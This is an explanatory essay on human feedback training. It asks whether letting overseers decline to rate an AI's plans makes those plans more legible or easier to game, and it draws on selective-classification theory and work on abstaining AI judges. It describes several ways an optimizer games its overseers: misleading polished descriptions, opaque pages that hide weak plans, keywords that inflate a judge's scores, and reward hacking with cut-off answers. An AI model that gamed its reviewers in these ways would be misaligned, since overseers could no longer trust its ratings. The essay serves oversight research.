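# When human overseers may decline to rate an AI's plans: do the plans become more legible or more gameable?

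## What does it mean for an overseer to abstain?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments. Developers use it when they cannot specify a good output in code but expect people to recognise one. People rate the system's outputs, and a training process adjusts the system towards outputs that earn higher ratings. The overseer is the person whose judgment is used in training. The optimizer is the AI system together with the process that adjusts it. The term does not imply intention, because a process that keeps whatever scores well will end up with high-scoring outputs, whatever the reason for their scores.

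Some rating schemes let the overseer abstain, which means declining to rate a case. A system trained under such a scheme will adapt to the abstentions as well as to the ratings, but it is not obvious whether this will make its plans more legible or more gameable.

Suppose a hospital asks an AI system how to allocate its beds over the winter. The system writes an eighty-page plan that sets out which ward gives up beds when the emergency department fills, when the hospital cancels routine surgery, and where patients go when every ward is full. It also writes a one-page description of the plan. A reviewer with ten minutes reads only the description and marks the plan good, bad or "cannot judge". Around page 50, the plan sends overflow patients to a recovery unit that has too few nurses at weekends. In the description, this becomes "spare capacity in the recovery unit absorbs the peaks".

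### How ratings turn into training

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained systems to control simulated robots and play Atari games without access to the score. Developers later used variants of the method for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. It runs as a loop:

1. The system acts, and the software picks out pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long.
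2. A person watches both clips and picks the better one.
3. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these picks.
4. Reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward, adjusts the system towards behaviour that the reward model scores highly. New clips then go to the raters.

The reward model gives each clip a number, r. The difference between two clips' numbers determines the predicted chance that a person prefers one of them:

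P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Equal numbers give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the numbers so that the predictions fit the recorded picks as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues also built in a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because raters still make mistakes when one clip is far better.

The reward model saves human time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that training a simulated robot to do a backflip used about 900 human judgments, made in under an hour, while the system built up some 70 hours of experience. In the hospital, the reward model would learn which descriptions reviewers mark as good, and the system would then train on thousands of plans that no reviewer opens.

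The reviewer there rates one plan at a time. For language models, reviewers still usually pick between two answers, according to Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF. *JudgmentBench* (2026) lists scoring against a rubric, a set of written criteria, as the other dominant method in fields without automatic checks. All of these methods depend on a person who is able to judge.

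A system trained in this way can drift from what its raters wanted, and one cause is a reward model that fails to predict their judgments. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the aim of Pong. The system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same volley over and over. Collecting comparisons throughout training guards against this because raters see the odd behaviour and can mark it down.

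Collecting more ratings doesn't help when the raters are mistaken. OpenAI's post describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled evaluators into thinking it was grasping the object. The developers then added thick white lines to the scene to help people estimate depth. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a post about a research paper on this problem, explains that training on evaluators' ratings can favour bad behaviour if that behaviour can look better to them than it is. Letting evaluators abstain would probably have done little to prevent the robot's false grasp, because people abstain only when they have doubts, and the clip looked easy to judge.

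### Ties, bad ratings and vetoes

Human raters have been able to abstain since this form of training began. The contractors who compared clips in 2017 could choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". They were told to choose "tie" when the clips looked about the same, and "can't tell" when they didn't understand the clips or found them hard to evaluate. In a task where a robot balances a pendulum, they were told to expect many ties when the pendulum had fallen in both clips, and many "can't tells" when it had swung off the side of the screen. For the Atari games, they were told to keep "can't tell" to a minimum and use it only when truly confused.

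A tie and an abstention also had different effects on training. Christiano and colleagues recorded a tie as half a vote for each clip, which pulls the two reward numbers together, but left a "can't tell" out of the data. A tie is informative because it records a judgment that the two clips are about equally good, which an abstaining overseer has not made. For example, a reviewer who cannot follow either of two bed plans has no grounds for calling them equal.

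Later work often blurs this distinction. *When Labelers Stay Silent* proposes letting annotators "stay silent", but defines silence as a tie, for pairs whose difference in quality is too small for the annotator to detect. The method then sorts ties into "both good" and "both bad", which requires someone to assess both answers. An abstaining overseer cannot do this. The paper reports that small AI evaluators with well-modelled ties can train a system better than human experts who must always pick a winner. This is good evidence for recording ties, but we can learn little from it about abstention.

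In *Explainable AI-Generated Image Detection RewardBench* (2025), annotators had separate buttons for "Tie" and "Both Bad". They agreed with each other on 68.0% of all items, and on 98.3% of those where both had named a clear winner. Some of that gap exists because fewer possible answers leave less room to disagree, but nearly all the disagreement was on items where at least one annotator had named no winner. Annotators who could not judge an item had no button for that, so if any of them pressed "Tie", their answers can't be distinguished from actual ties.

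A bad rating is a judgment, even when it is treated like an abstention in the data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 40,000 comparisons of AI answers, which NVIDIA released for training reward models. Annotators either chose between two answers on a six-step scale with no tie or marked "Neither response is valid". The guidelines allowed that mark only when both answers scored 2 or less out of 5 for helpfulness, so it amounts to two bad ratings. The developers then removed every item on which even one annotator had used it. As with the "can't tell" comparisons of 2017, the reward model was not trained on these items, but the annotators who marked them had understood the answers well enough to judge them bad.

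The step closest to abstention in that project came before any rating. Annotators first checked each task against a list of flags and left it unrated if any flag applied. Several flags concerned policy, such as personal data or unsafe content. Others covered tasks beyond the annotator's competence. For instance, annotators outside the coding group skipped tasks that required reading or writing non-trivial code.

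A veto differs from all of these because it decides what happens to the plan. The hospital's director can veto a plan that reviewers rated good, for example because of its cost, and the hospital can carry out a plan on which a reviewer abstained. If the hospital bars unrated plans from going ahead, every abstention has the effect of a veto but still contains no opinion about the plan. Abstention by the AI is a separate subject, which *AgentAbstain* (2026) covers by testing whether AI agents know when not to act.

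### Legible, apparently legible, gameable

A plan is legible to the extent that an overseer with limited time judges it correctly from its description. To measure this, the hospital could give a panel of experienced planners the full eighty pages and a week to decide whether the plan is good. A hundred reviewers would then get the one-page description and ten minutes each. The share who reach the panel's verdict measures the plan's legibility. "Cannot judge" does not count towards that share, because a reviewer who abstains has not judged the plan correctly, even though they have made no mistake. The measure is only as reliable as the panel's verdict. Christiano and colleagues had a more reliable check in their standard tasks, because the true score existed and they had only hidden it from the system.

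Apparent legibility is how willing overseers are to rate a plan and how confident they are in their ratings, whether or not those ratings are correct. The hospital can measure it without a panel by counting the reviewers who give a verdict and asking them how sure they are.

The two can diverge because people take certain surface features as signs of quality. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) valued dense answers with many references even when the references were irrelevant or not credible, and they sometimes rewarded fluency and length that made errors easier to miss. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators scored AI reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Across 60 instances, comprehensiveness scores had almost no correlation with whether the AI correctly predicted the court's decision (r = 0.08). The true correlation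 may be stronger, because the annotators' agreement on comprehensiveness was barely better than chance by the study's own measure, and noisy scores push any correlation towards zero. Comprehensiveness also differs from a reader's readiness to give a verdict. Still, a text that looks thorough seems to be weak evidence that its conclusion is right.

An oversight scheme is gameable to the extent that a system can raise its ratings without improving its plans. The direct test is to hold the plans fixed, let the optimizer rewrite only their descriptions, and measure how much the ratings rise. Part of any rise may be harmless, since a clearer description can help reviewers recognize a good plan. Plans that the panel judged weak give a clearer measure of gaming, because every additional "good" rating for them is a mistake. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that users' ratings of AI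 systems reflected their expectations more than the systems' performance, which gives some reason to expect a rise. Whether reviewers of long plans behave the same way is untested.

The abstention rate takes no extra work to collect, but it is a poor stand-in for legibility, as some invented figures show. Suppose reviewers look at 100 plans before and after the system adapts to the reviewers, and it can adapt in one of two ways.

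| | Judged correctly | Judged wrongly | "Cannot judge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 48 | 12 | 40 |
| After, with clearer plans | 83 | 12 | 5 |
| After, with smoother descriptions | 50 | 45 | 5 |

Abstentions fall from 40 to 5 in both cases, but nearly all of the new verdicts are right with clearer plans and wrong with smoother descriptions. Reviewers may feel equally confident either way. Only someone who knows the right verdicts for at least a sample of the plans can tell the two cases apart.

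### How the optimizer may respond

Training may favour clearer plans. Reviewers abstain when they can't follow eighty pages of interlocking rules, so a plan with a single overflow rule, and the number of nurses printed next to it, is more likely to get a verdict. The reviewer can then see the weekend problem and mark the plan down, and later plans no longer contain it. If this happened, abstentions would fall and agreement with the panel would rise. However, a rule simple enough to check in ten minutes may use the beds less well than a complicated one.

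Training may also change only the descriptions of the plans. Suppose reviewers tend to abstain whenever the page mentions staffing in the recovery unit, because it raises questions they can't settle in ten minutes. If training rewards verdicts, the descriptions will stop mentioning staffing, and they may add a confident total and a few references. This can happen even if nothing in the system represents the reviewers' doubts or aims to remove them, because pages that don't mention staffing score better on average. Abstentions would again fall, while agreement with the panel stayed the same or got worse.

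Alternatively, weak plans may collect among the unrated ones. If reviewers give a weak plan a bad mark when they understand it and no mark when they don't, an opaque description protects it. The strength of this incentive depends on how training rewards an unrated plan. A system's own text can determine whether anyone rates it. Under the guidelines that Wang and colleagues used, annotators outside the coding group had to skip a task if either answer contained non-trivial code, even if the user hadn't asked for any. The answers in that dataset came from 17 existing models, so no system had adapted to the rule, but one trained under it for many rounds could learn to put code into its weakest answers.

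Abstentions would then rise, but only for weak plans, and the hospital would notice only if the panel also examined plans that nobody had rated. If the system also wrote clearer descriptions of its strong plans, the overall abstention rate might hardly change.

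## When should an evaluator decline to judge a case?

Reviewers who answer "cannot judge" at every doubt give few verdicts, but if they never use that answer, some of their verdicts will be guesses. Selective classification, a field of statistics and machine learning, studies when a classifier (a procedure that sorts cases into categories) should answer "don't know". Researchers developed the theory for computer programs, but its basic rule uses only the chance of error and how bad each outcome would be, so it also applies to a person who marks plans good or bad. The experiments used image classifiers and AI judges, so their results apply to human overseers only by analogy.

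### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow published the rule in 1957 in work on character recognition, and wrote about the tradeoff between errors and rejections again in 1970. The rule sets the cost of a wrong verdict at 1, a correct one at 0 and an abstention at c. Suppose a wrong verdict on a bed plan costs the hospital £50,000 on average, and an unrated plan goes to the panel of experienced planners, whose time costs £10,000. Then c is 10,000/50,000, or 0.2.

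Let p be the chance that the overseer's verdict on a plan would be wrong. The expected costs are:

- if the overseer rates the plan: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p
- if the overseer abstains: c

The overseer should therefore abstain when p is greater than c. The total cost is the sum of the costs of the individual plans, so making the lower-cost choice for each plan minimizes the total. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives Chow's result in the same form, as a rule to abstain whenever the risk of misclassification exceeds the cost of rejecting the case.

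Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016) explain in *Learning with Rejection* that, with two possible verdicts, the penalty for abstaining, c, matters only between 0 and 1/2, on a scale where a wrong verdict has a penalty of 1. A coin toss is right half the time, so the overseer gains nothing by abstaining if c is 1/2 or more. If c is 0, the overseer should abstain on every case. If c is 0.2, the overseer should abstain on any plan whose chance of being good is between 20% and 80%.

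An overseer has 100 plans to rate. The overseer's verdict would be right 95% of the time for 50 of them, 75% for another 30, and 55% for the other 20. The chances of error are therefore 5%, 25% and 45%. Only 5% is below c, so the overseer should rate the first 50 plans and decline to rate the rest.

| The overseer rates | Expected errors | Error rate among rated plans | Total cost at c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
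| all 100 plans | 19 | 19% | 19 |
| the 80 clearest | 10 | 12.5% | 14 |
| the 50 clearest | 2.5 | 5% | 12.5 |
| none | 0 | – | 20 |

Rating the 30 middling plans adds 7.5 expected errors, while leaving them unrated adds a penalty of 6, so a slightly higher c would reverse the decision. At c = 0.3, the overseer should rate 80 plans.

### Risk against coverage

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) describe a selective classifier with two numbers in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. Coverage is the share of cases that get a verdict, and selective risk is the average loss among those cases, which here means the error rate among rated plans. In the table, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% lowers selective risk from 19% to 5%. El-Yaniv and Wiener call this the risk-coverage trade-off, and the best achievable risk at each level of coverage forms a curve.

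Chow's rule uses c to pick a point on that curve, but c can be hard to estimate. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, where there is no obvious way to set c for the handover. An alternative is to fix a maximum selective risk and then cover as many cases as possible, an approach that *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) presents alongside the cost-based model.

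Chow's rule and a risk target can give different results for the same plan. If the target caps the average error rate at 10%, the overseer could rate the 50 clearest plans and 16 of the middling ones, with 6.5 expected errors among the 66. Each of those 16 has a 25% chance of error, so Chow's rule at c = 0.2 would leave it unrated. The risk target allows them because the clearest plans lower the average. A hospital that cares about the worst plans it approves should therefore be wary of a target that limits only the average.

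El-Yaniv and Wiener also studied an evaluator who must never err. Suppose there is a finite list of candidate rules for telling good plans from bad, and one of them is always right. The evaluator discards every rule that gets any past labelled case wrong, then gives a verdict only where all the remaining rules agree. The correct rule is never discarded, so a unanimous verdict can't be wrong. Coverage approaches 100% as labelled cases accumulate, but this isn't guaranteed when the list of rules is infinite. Even for linear classifiers, which separate two categories with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions, El-Yaniv and Wiener found a distribution of cases on which such an evaluator has to decline every case.

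### Guarantees from labelled cases

Chow's solution assumes that the evaluator knows the relevant probabilities. A real overseer only has a sense of how sure they are, and someone has to test how well that predicts whether they are right. Geifman and El-Yaniv do this for a classifier, using cases whose right answers are known. They sort the cases by the classifier's confidence and search for a threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted cases below a chosen target, allowing for sampling error.

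The allowance matters most when labels are scarce. If an overseer's true error rate were 10%, a run of 22 verdicts would still contain no errors about 10% of the time, since 0.9²² ≈ 0.098. So the hospital would need at least 22 correct verdicts in a row to claim, with 90% confidence, an error rate of at most 10%. Testing several thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by luck, so more verdicts are needed. Balaji (2026) calculates in *Certified by Abstention* that a standard method with 20 candidate thresholds needs at least 51 verdicts, all correct, which would take about a year for a panel that spends a week on each plan.

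Geifman and El-Yaniv had thousands of labelled images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, their classifier mislabelled about 6.5% of images when it had to label them all. When it could decline and the target error rate was 1%, it labelled 78.6% of new images and got 0.92% of those wrong. On ImageNet, a much harder collection, the method guaranteed with 99.9% probability an error rate of at most 2% while labelling almost 60% of images. An ImageNet answer counted as correct if the right label was among the classifier's five best guesses.

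Their bound on the error rate holds even if confidence doesn't track correctness, provided that future cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. If confident verdicts are no more accurate than hesitant ones, no threshold helps much, and the procedure can only certify a risk well above the target. Unreliable confidence therefore reduces coverage. An overseer who applies Chow's rule directly to their own feeling of certainty has no such bound, so unreliable confidence leads to more errors instead.

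### AI judges that abstain

Developers increasingly use language models as judges in place of human raters, which has made the question of when a judge should abstain a practical one. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, built a system of such judges that compare two answers and give a verdict only when they are confident enough. It comes with this guarantee:

P(the verdict matches the human majority, given that the judge gives one) ≥ 1 − α

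Here α is the rate of disagreement the user will tolerate. The guarantee can fail if the labelled sample happens to be unrepresentative, but the chance of this is at most δ, which Jung and colleagues set at 10%.

The system works in three steps:

1. It estimates the judge's confidence. The judge model sees examples of one annotator's preferences and predicts the verdict, then repeats this for other annotators. Confidence is high when the predictions agree.
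2. It sets a threshold for each judge on a small set of human-labelled comparisons, usually 500. It starts from a very strict threshold and lowers it for as long as the upper bound on disagreement stays within α.
3. It gives each new comparison to the cheapest judge first. If that judge's confidence is below its threshold, the case goes to a stronger one. If the strongest judge is also unsure, the case gets no verdict.

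The first step, simulating annotators, was necessary because the models were otherwise overconfident. When GPT-4 judged answers to a standard set of chat instructions, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.217. Simulating annotators cut the gap to 0.095.

On a set of text summaries, with a target of 90% agreement with people, the system gave verdicts on 55.7% of comparisons and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. A simpler rule, which accepted GPT-4's verdict whenever the model's stated probability was high enough, gave verdicts on 89.6% of comparisons but met the target in only 42.0% of splits. On conversations with chat assistants, with a target of 85%, the system gave verdicts on 63.2% of comparisons and met the target in 91.0% of splits. When GPT-4 judged every comparison in this set, it agreed with people about 78% of the time.

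The system seems to abstain on cases that people also find hard. Human annotators agreed with the majority 81.5% of the time on comparisons that the system left unrated, and 90.2% on those it rated. The rated and unrated comparisons did not differ significantly in how similar their two answers were in length or wording. But the guarantee concerns agreement with people, who can all make the same mistake. If most annotators wrongly believed that the robot hand in front of the camera was grasping the object, a judge that predicted their verdict would still count as correct.

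Later work has mostly tried to recover coverage. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) shows the judge each pair in both orders and averages the results, so a judge that favours whichever answer comes first averages near 50% and abstains. A threshold is allowed if the number of errors among accepted labelled cases, plus one, is at most α times the number accepted. With a target of 10%, three errors in 40 would pass and four would not. Actual error rates were between 9.7% and 9.9% on three benchmarks. Coverage ranged from 24.6% for the smallest judge on the hardest benchmark to 98.3% for a larger judge on an easier one. The guarantee is weaker than that of Jung and colleagues because it holds on average over labelled samples, and a particular sample may do worse.

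An unsure judge can also look for more evidence before it abstains. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), the judge checks answers to factual questions and runs a web search when its confidence is too low. With a target error rate of 20%, searching raised the share of questions one judge rated from 7% to 82%. With a target of 10%, the same judge rated only 2% even with the search, so the large gain depends on accepting a higher error rate. In 14–29% of cases, the search made the judge less sure. The hospital's reviewer could similarly open the full plan at the relevant page.

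*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends the approach to choices among more than two answers. The judge first makes a shortlist that contains, with high probability, the answer people like best. It picks a single answer only if a further test certifies the choice, and otherwise abstains or passes the case on. A shortlist might suit the hospital, where a reviewer who can't name the best of six plans may still be able to rule out three.

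### When confidence misleads

Chow's rule works for an overseer whose confidence tracks correctness, meaning that it is calibrated and ranks cases well. A calibrated overseer who feels 85% certain is right 85% of the time. An overseer with a good ranking feels more certain about the plans they are more likely to judge correctly. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, show that ranking matters more for the trade-off between risk and coverage. Rescaling confidence, for example by subtracting ten points from every rating, doesn't change the order of the cases, so the overseer still judges the same cases at any given coverage.

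Rabanser and Papernot compare real classifiers with an ideal one that ranks all its correct answers above all its wrong ones. An overseer who ranked plans this well could rate 81 of the 100 plans without error. They trace the gap between real classifiers and the ideal to several causes, including inherently ambiguous cases, a classifier too simple for its task, bad ranking, small samples and changes in the data. Labelling more cases helps with small samples but not with ambiguous plans.

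Now suppose the optimizer rewrites the descriptions of the 20 hardest plans without changing the plans themselves. The overseer still judges them correctly only 55% of the time, but the polished descriptions make the overseer feel 85% certain of each verdict. The overseer therefore thinks the chance of error is 15%, which is below c, and rates the plans.

| | Plans rated | Errors the overseer expects | Actual expected errors | Actual error rate | Actual total cost |
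|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original descriptions | 50 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5% | 12.5 |
| Polished descriptions | 70 | 5.5 | 11.5 | 16% | 17.5 |

The total penalty has risen by 5, and most of the benefit of abstaining is gone, but the overseer believes the penalty has fallen. They expect 5.5 errors and 30 abstentions, for a total penalty of 11.5. The ranking has also become worse, since the overseer now rates plans they get right 55% of the time and leaves out plans they would get right 75% of the time. If they had filled the 20 extra places from the middling plans, they would have made 7.5 errors instead of the actual 11.5.

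One response is to stop relying on the overseer's confidence. Cortes and colleagues train two functions together, one that classifies cases and another that decides which to reject. In their example, cases lie along a line and the classifier divides them at a single point. Confidence is the distance from that point, but the unreliable cases all lie at one end of the line, some of them far from the point. A separate rejection function can easily single out these cases, which no confidence threshold can do. In their experiments, this approach did notably better than the best existing method based on confidence. A hospital could similarly send every plan that moves patients between more than four wards to the panel, however sure the reviewer feels. The optimizer might learn to evade that rule too, for example by counting two wards as one.

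### When cases are written to pass

These guarantees also assume that the cases do not change in response to the rule, which calibration on past cases can't establish. Suppose the hospital finds that reviewers who felt 85% certain about past plans were right 85% of the time. That figure describes a mix of plans, most of which probably felt clear because they were clear. An optimizer that is rewarded more when reviewers feel certain can produce the same feeling without making its plans clear, and the old figure does not apply to these new plans. A larger archive would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be an estimate about the old plans. Keeping the threshold secret wouldn't help much either, because the optimizer can learn from the ratings which descriptions passed.

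The size of the change matters. Sawarni and colleagues show that abstention can hedge against small shifts in the data for policies that assign treatments to patients. Jung and colleagues calibrated their judges on answers from one group of AI models and tested them on answers from another. The guarantee still held more than 90% of the time, with slightly lower coverage. But nobody had trained those models to satisfy the judges. In *SCOPE*, Badshah and colleagues list "strategic model behaviors" among the things that may weaken their guarantee.

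Balaji tested what happens when a system selects its answers to pass a verifier, a program that scores solutions. Seven language models solved school mathematics problems, and the verifier accepted solutions that scored above a certified threshold. The target error rate varied, and the certificate was supposed to fail at most 10% of the time. Balaji then had the system generate up to 32 solutions per problem and submit the one with the highest score. Of four combinations of model and verifier that still produced certificates, three had error rates 12–52% above the target. This required no training, only choosing among solutions that the model would have written anyway.

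A procedure that never issues a certificate makes no errors, so it counts as a success. In one of Balaji's simulations, without any selection, the procedure issued a certificate in only 0.4% of trials, and 69% of those certificates were wrong. Its overall failure rate was about 0.3%, far below the permitted 10%, so the certificates looked valid even though someone who acted only when one appeared would be wrong most of the time. A hospital that uses this kind of guarantee should check how often the certificates it receives are wrong.

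A certificate can stop holding when the cases change, even without any selection. When Balaji applied thresholds from one set of problems to others, the error rate exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 comparisons where the new problems were harder, and in none of the 27 where they were easier. An overseer whose AI system moves on to harder plans would face this problem even if the system never learned to polish its descriptions.

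Some evidence suggests that calibration can survive training. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) calibrated an AI judge on 1,024 mathematics answers from other models, froze it, and used its probabilities as the reward for training a small language model. The model's score on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about as much as when the reward came from an answer key. The judge's average calibration error on the new answers was 0.074, and Agnihotri and Kapoor saw no sign that the model was gaming it. However, they work for the company that built the judge, the judge was about fifteen times the size of the model it judged, and training lasted only 100 steps. A human overseer of a capable system would be in a much weaker position than this judge.

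The same judge did worse on problems that the small model mostly failed before training. On average, it gave the answers a 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were. Some of this gap may come from selecting hard problems, since a judge calibrated on a mix of problems will tend to expect too many correct answers in a hard subset. Even so, the judge was too confident on the problems where reliable abstention would have been most useful.

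*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that an optimizer found keywords that steeply raised an AI judge's scores without a matching improvement in the work. Refining the judge's instructions did not fix this, because the optimizer could exploit ambiguities in the new wording.

The obvious remedy is to keep checking the calibration. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) proposes calibrating a judge on a small set of trusted labels, then testing whether the calibration still holds for each new system. If it doesn't, the user recalibrates or makes no claim about the system's quality. For the 100 plans, a new check by the panel would show that verdicts that feel 85% certain are right only 55% of the time. The hospital could then require a felt certainty of 90%, which would return coverage to 50 plans and the error rate to 5%.

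The optimizer can respond to that as well. If the next round of descriptions makes the reviewer feel 95% certain about the hardest plans, the reviewer can't distinguish them from the 50 clear ones. The error rate in the combined group is 16%, and no confidence threshold can reduce it without rejecting the whole group. A hospital with a 10% target could then certify nothing. Regular checks would still keep it from trusting bad verdicts, but it would lose nearly all its coverage. A separate body of theory models cases that respond to whatever rule the evaluator adopts.

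El-Yaniv and Wiener's zero-error method doesn't require new cases to resemble old ones, but it does require that what the evaluator sees determines the right answer. If that holds and the correct rule is among the survivors, their unanimous verdict is right even for a case designed to mislead. A one-page description of a bed plan may not meet that requirement, because a plan with enough weekend nurses in the recovery unit and a plan with too few can have the same description. No rule based only on that page can be right about both, so the reviewer would have to look at the staffing figures on page 50.

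## What does an unrated plan earn the system that wrote it?

When a reviewer marks a bed plan "cannot judge", the training process can leave the plan out, give it a middling score, penalize it or get a rating from someone else. Each of these works like a reward, even if nobody intended one. The abstention payoff, a, is the reward the optimizer in effect receives for an unrated plan. It is separate from c in Chow's rule, which is what an unrated plan costs the hospital. For example, an unrated plan may take up £10,000 of the panel's time while training treats it as an average plan.

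### When an opaque description pays

Suppose ratings run from 0 for a bad plan to 1 for a good one. Reviewers either rate a plan or abstain, so a description earns on average:

expected reward = P(rated) × mean rating + P(unrated) × a

The mean rating is the average among reviewers who give one. Now take a single bad plan and three possible descriptions of it, with invented numbers. With an opaque description, reviewers abstain 80% of the time, and those who rate the plan give it 0.2 on average. With a clear description, they abstain 10% of the time and again give it 0.2. With a polished but misleading description, they abstain 10% of the time and give it 0.8. The expected rewards are:

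- opaque: 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8a = 0.04 + 0.8a
- clear: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1a = 0.18 + 0.1a
- polished: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1a = 0.72 + 0.1a

| Description | a = −1 | a = 0 | a = 0.2 | a = 0.5 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | −0.76 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Clear | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Polished | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

The opaque description earns more than the clear one when a exceeds 0.2, the rating the plan gets when reviewers understand it. In general, if two descriptions lead to the same mean rating m, the more opaque one earns more by the difference in their abstention rates times (a − m). At a = 0.5, a plan that would score 0.2 gains from an opaque description and a plan that would score 0.8 loses, so weak plans collect among the unrated ones.

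Opacity also weakens the incentive to improve a plan. If a better plan would raise the mean rating from 0.2 to 0.6, the expected reward rises by 0.36 with the clear description but only by 0.08 with the opaque one, because most reviewers decline to rate a plan when its description is opaque.

The polished description earns 0.54 more than the clear one at every value of a, because reviewers abstain equally often on both. It also earns more than the opaque one until a reaches about 0.97. A low abstention payoff therefore discourages opacity but does not favour a clear description over a misleading one. The clear description earns more than the polished one only if polishing lowers the optimizer's net payoff by more than 0.54, for example because misleading pages are hard to produce or because an audit catches them.

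The hospital could instead remove the "cannot judge" option and make reviewers guess. If their guesses average 0.5, the expected reward is the same as with a = 0.5, and so is the optimizer's incentive. Abstention changes that incentive only when its reward differs from the average guess. Even when the two are equal, abstention removes the noise of individual guesses, and the hospital learns which plans its reviewers could not follow. Guesses may also depend on how a page looks. If reviewers who are lost guess 0.7 for pages that look thorough and 0.3 for the rest, forced ratings reward looking thorough, while a fixed reward for abstaining would not.

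The relative reward for abstaining affects how a model learns to behave, at least when the model abstains rather than the judge. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small language model on school mathematics problems, where a correct answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer carried a penalty. The model was right about 70% of the time when it answered, so abstaining should score better on average once the penalty exceeds 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. In both runs with a penalty of about 9, the model ended up answering at most 3% of new problems. In the only run with a penalty of about 3, it kept answering, which Bottman and Oblomkov attribute to its accuracy improving during training.

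There are five main ways to treat an unrated plan. Dropping the plan appears twice in the table because its effect depends on where in training it happens.

| Treatment of an unrated plan | Abstention payoff |
|---|---|
| Dropped when training the system | About the average rating of the other plans |
| Dropped when training the reward model | Whatever the reward model predicts |
| Given a neutral score | That score |
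| Penalized | Less than the worst rating |
| Blocked from execution | Depends on whether training counts ratings or results |
| Passed to a better-informed judge | That judge's rating |

### Dropping plans when training the system

Many training methods judge each output against a baseline, usually an average. Dropping an unrated plan gives it neither credit nor blame, which under these methods amounts to rating it average. Dropping is therefore less neutral than it seems, but it is common. For instance, the training method in *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) ignores any answer in an invalid format, even if the number in it is correct.

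Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for training language models, shows how this works. The system writes several outputs for the same task, and GRPO calculates each output's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that output's reward. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. The standard version also divides this difference by the spread of the rewards, but the following example omits that step.

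Suppose the system writes four bed plans. Reviewers rate three of them 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and abstain on the fourth, which the panel would rate 0.2. The advantages depend on what happens to the fourth plan.

| Treatment of the fourth plan | Plan rated 0.9 | Plan rated 0.6 | Plan rated 0.3 | Fourth plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | +0.30 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Scored 0.5 | +0.33 | +0.03 | −0.28 | −0.08 |
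| Scored 0 | +0.45 | +0.15 | −0.15 | −0.45 |
| Penalized with −1 | +0.70 | +0.40 | +0.10 | −1.20 |
| Rated 0.2 by the panel | +0.40 | +0.10 | −0.20 | −0.30 |

Dropping the plan has the same effect as giving it 0.6, the average of the three rated plans, so it avoids the −0.30 that the panel's rating would have given it. Any plan that is worse than average gains from going unrated, and the average rises as the system improves. When plans average 0.3, only very weak ones benefit, but when they average 0.8, even a plan worth 0.7 benefits.

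The closest evidence comes from answers that run out of space. Developers limit the length of answers during training, and an answer cut off at the limit has no final result to check, much like a plan that a reviewer could not finish reading. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, trained language models on mathematics problems with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A correct answer earned 1, and wrong or cut-off answers earned 0. They show that the expected reward on a problem is then:

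P(not cut off) × accuracy of complete answers

This is the formula for expected reward above with a = 0. The system can raise its expected reward by finishing more answers or by getting more of the finished ones right. At the start of training, about 40% of answers were cut off. That share fell sharply over the first 100 steps, so more answers got a score, which explains most of the early rise in overall accuracy. The accuracy of complete answers dropped over the same steps and improved only later. Some of the drop may have come from harder problems, whose answers had previously been cut off and so left out of this measure.

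He and colleagues then tried dropping the cut-off answers. The accuracy of complete answers now rose as intended, but the share of cut-off answers rose steadily too, and overall accuracy on the training problems fell. They write that this "appears to be a form of reward hacking". The abstention payoff may explain this, since an answer likely to be wrong did better if it ran past the limit. Another version counted the cut-off answers as zeros in the group's average but did not train on them, and its results fell in between.

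When He and colleagues tested the models with a 32,000-token limit, all the treatments gave the same accuracy, so they went back to scoring cut-off answers as 0. In one model, the first stage of this training shortened the average answer from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 with little change in accuracy.

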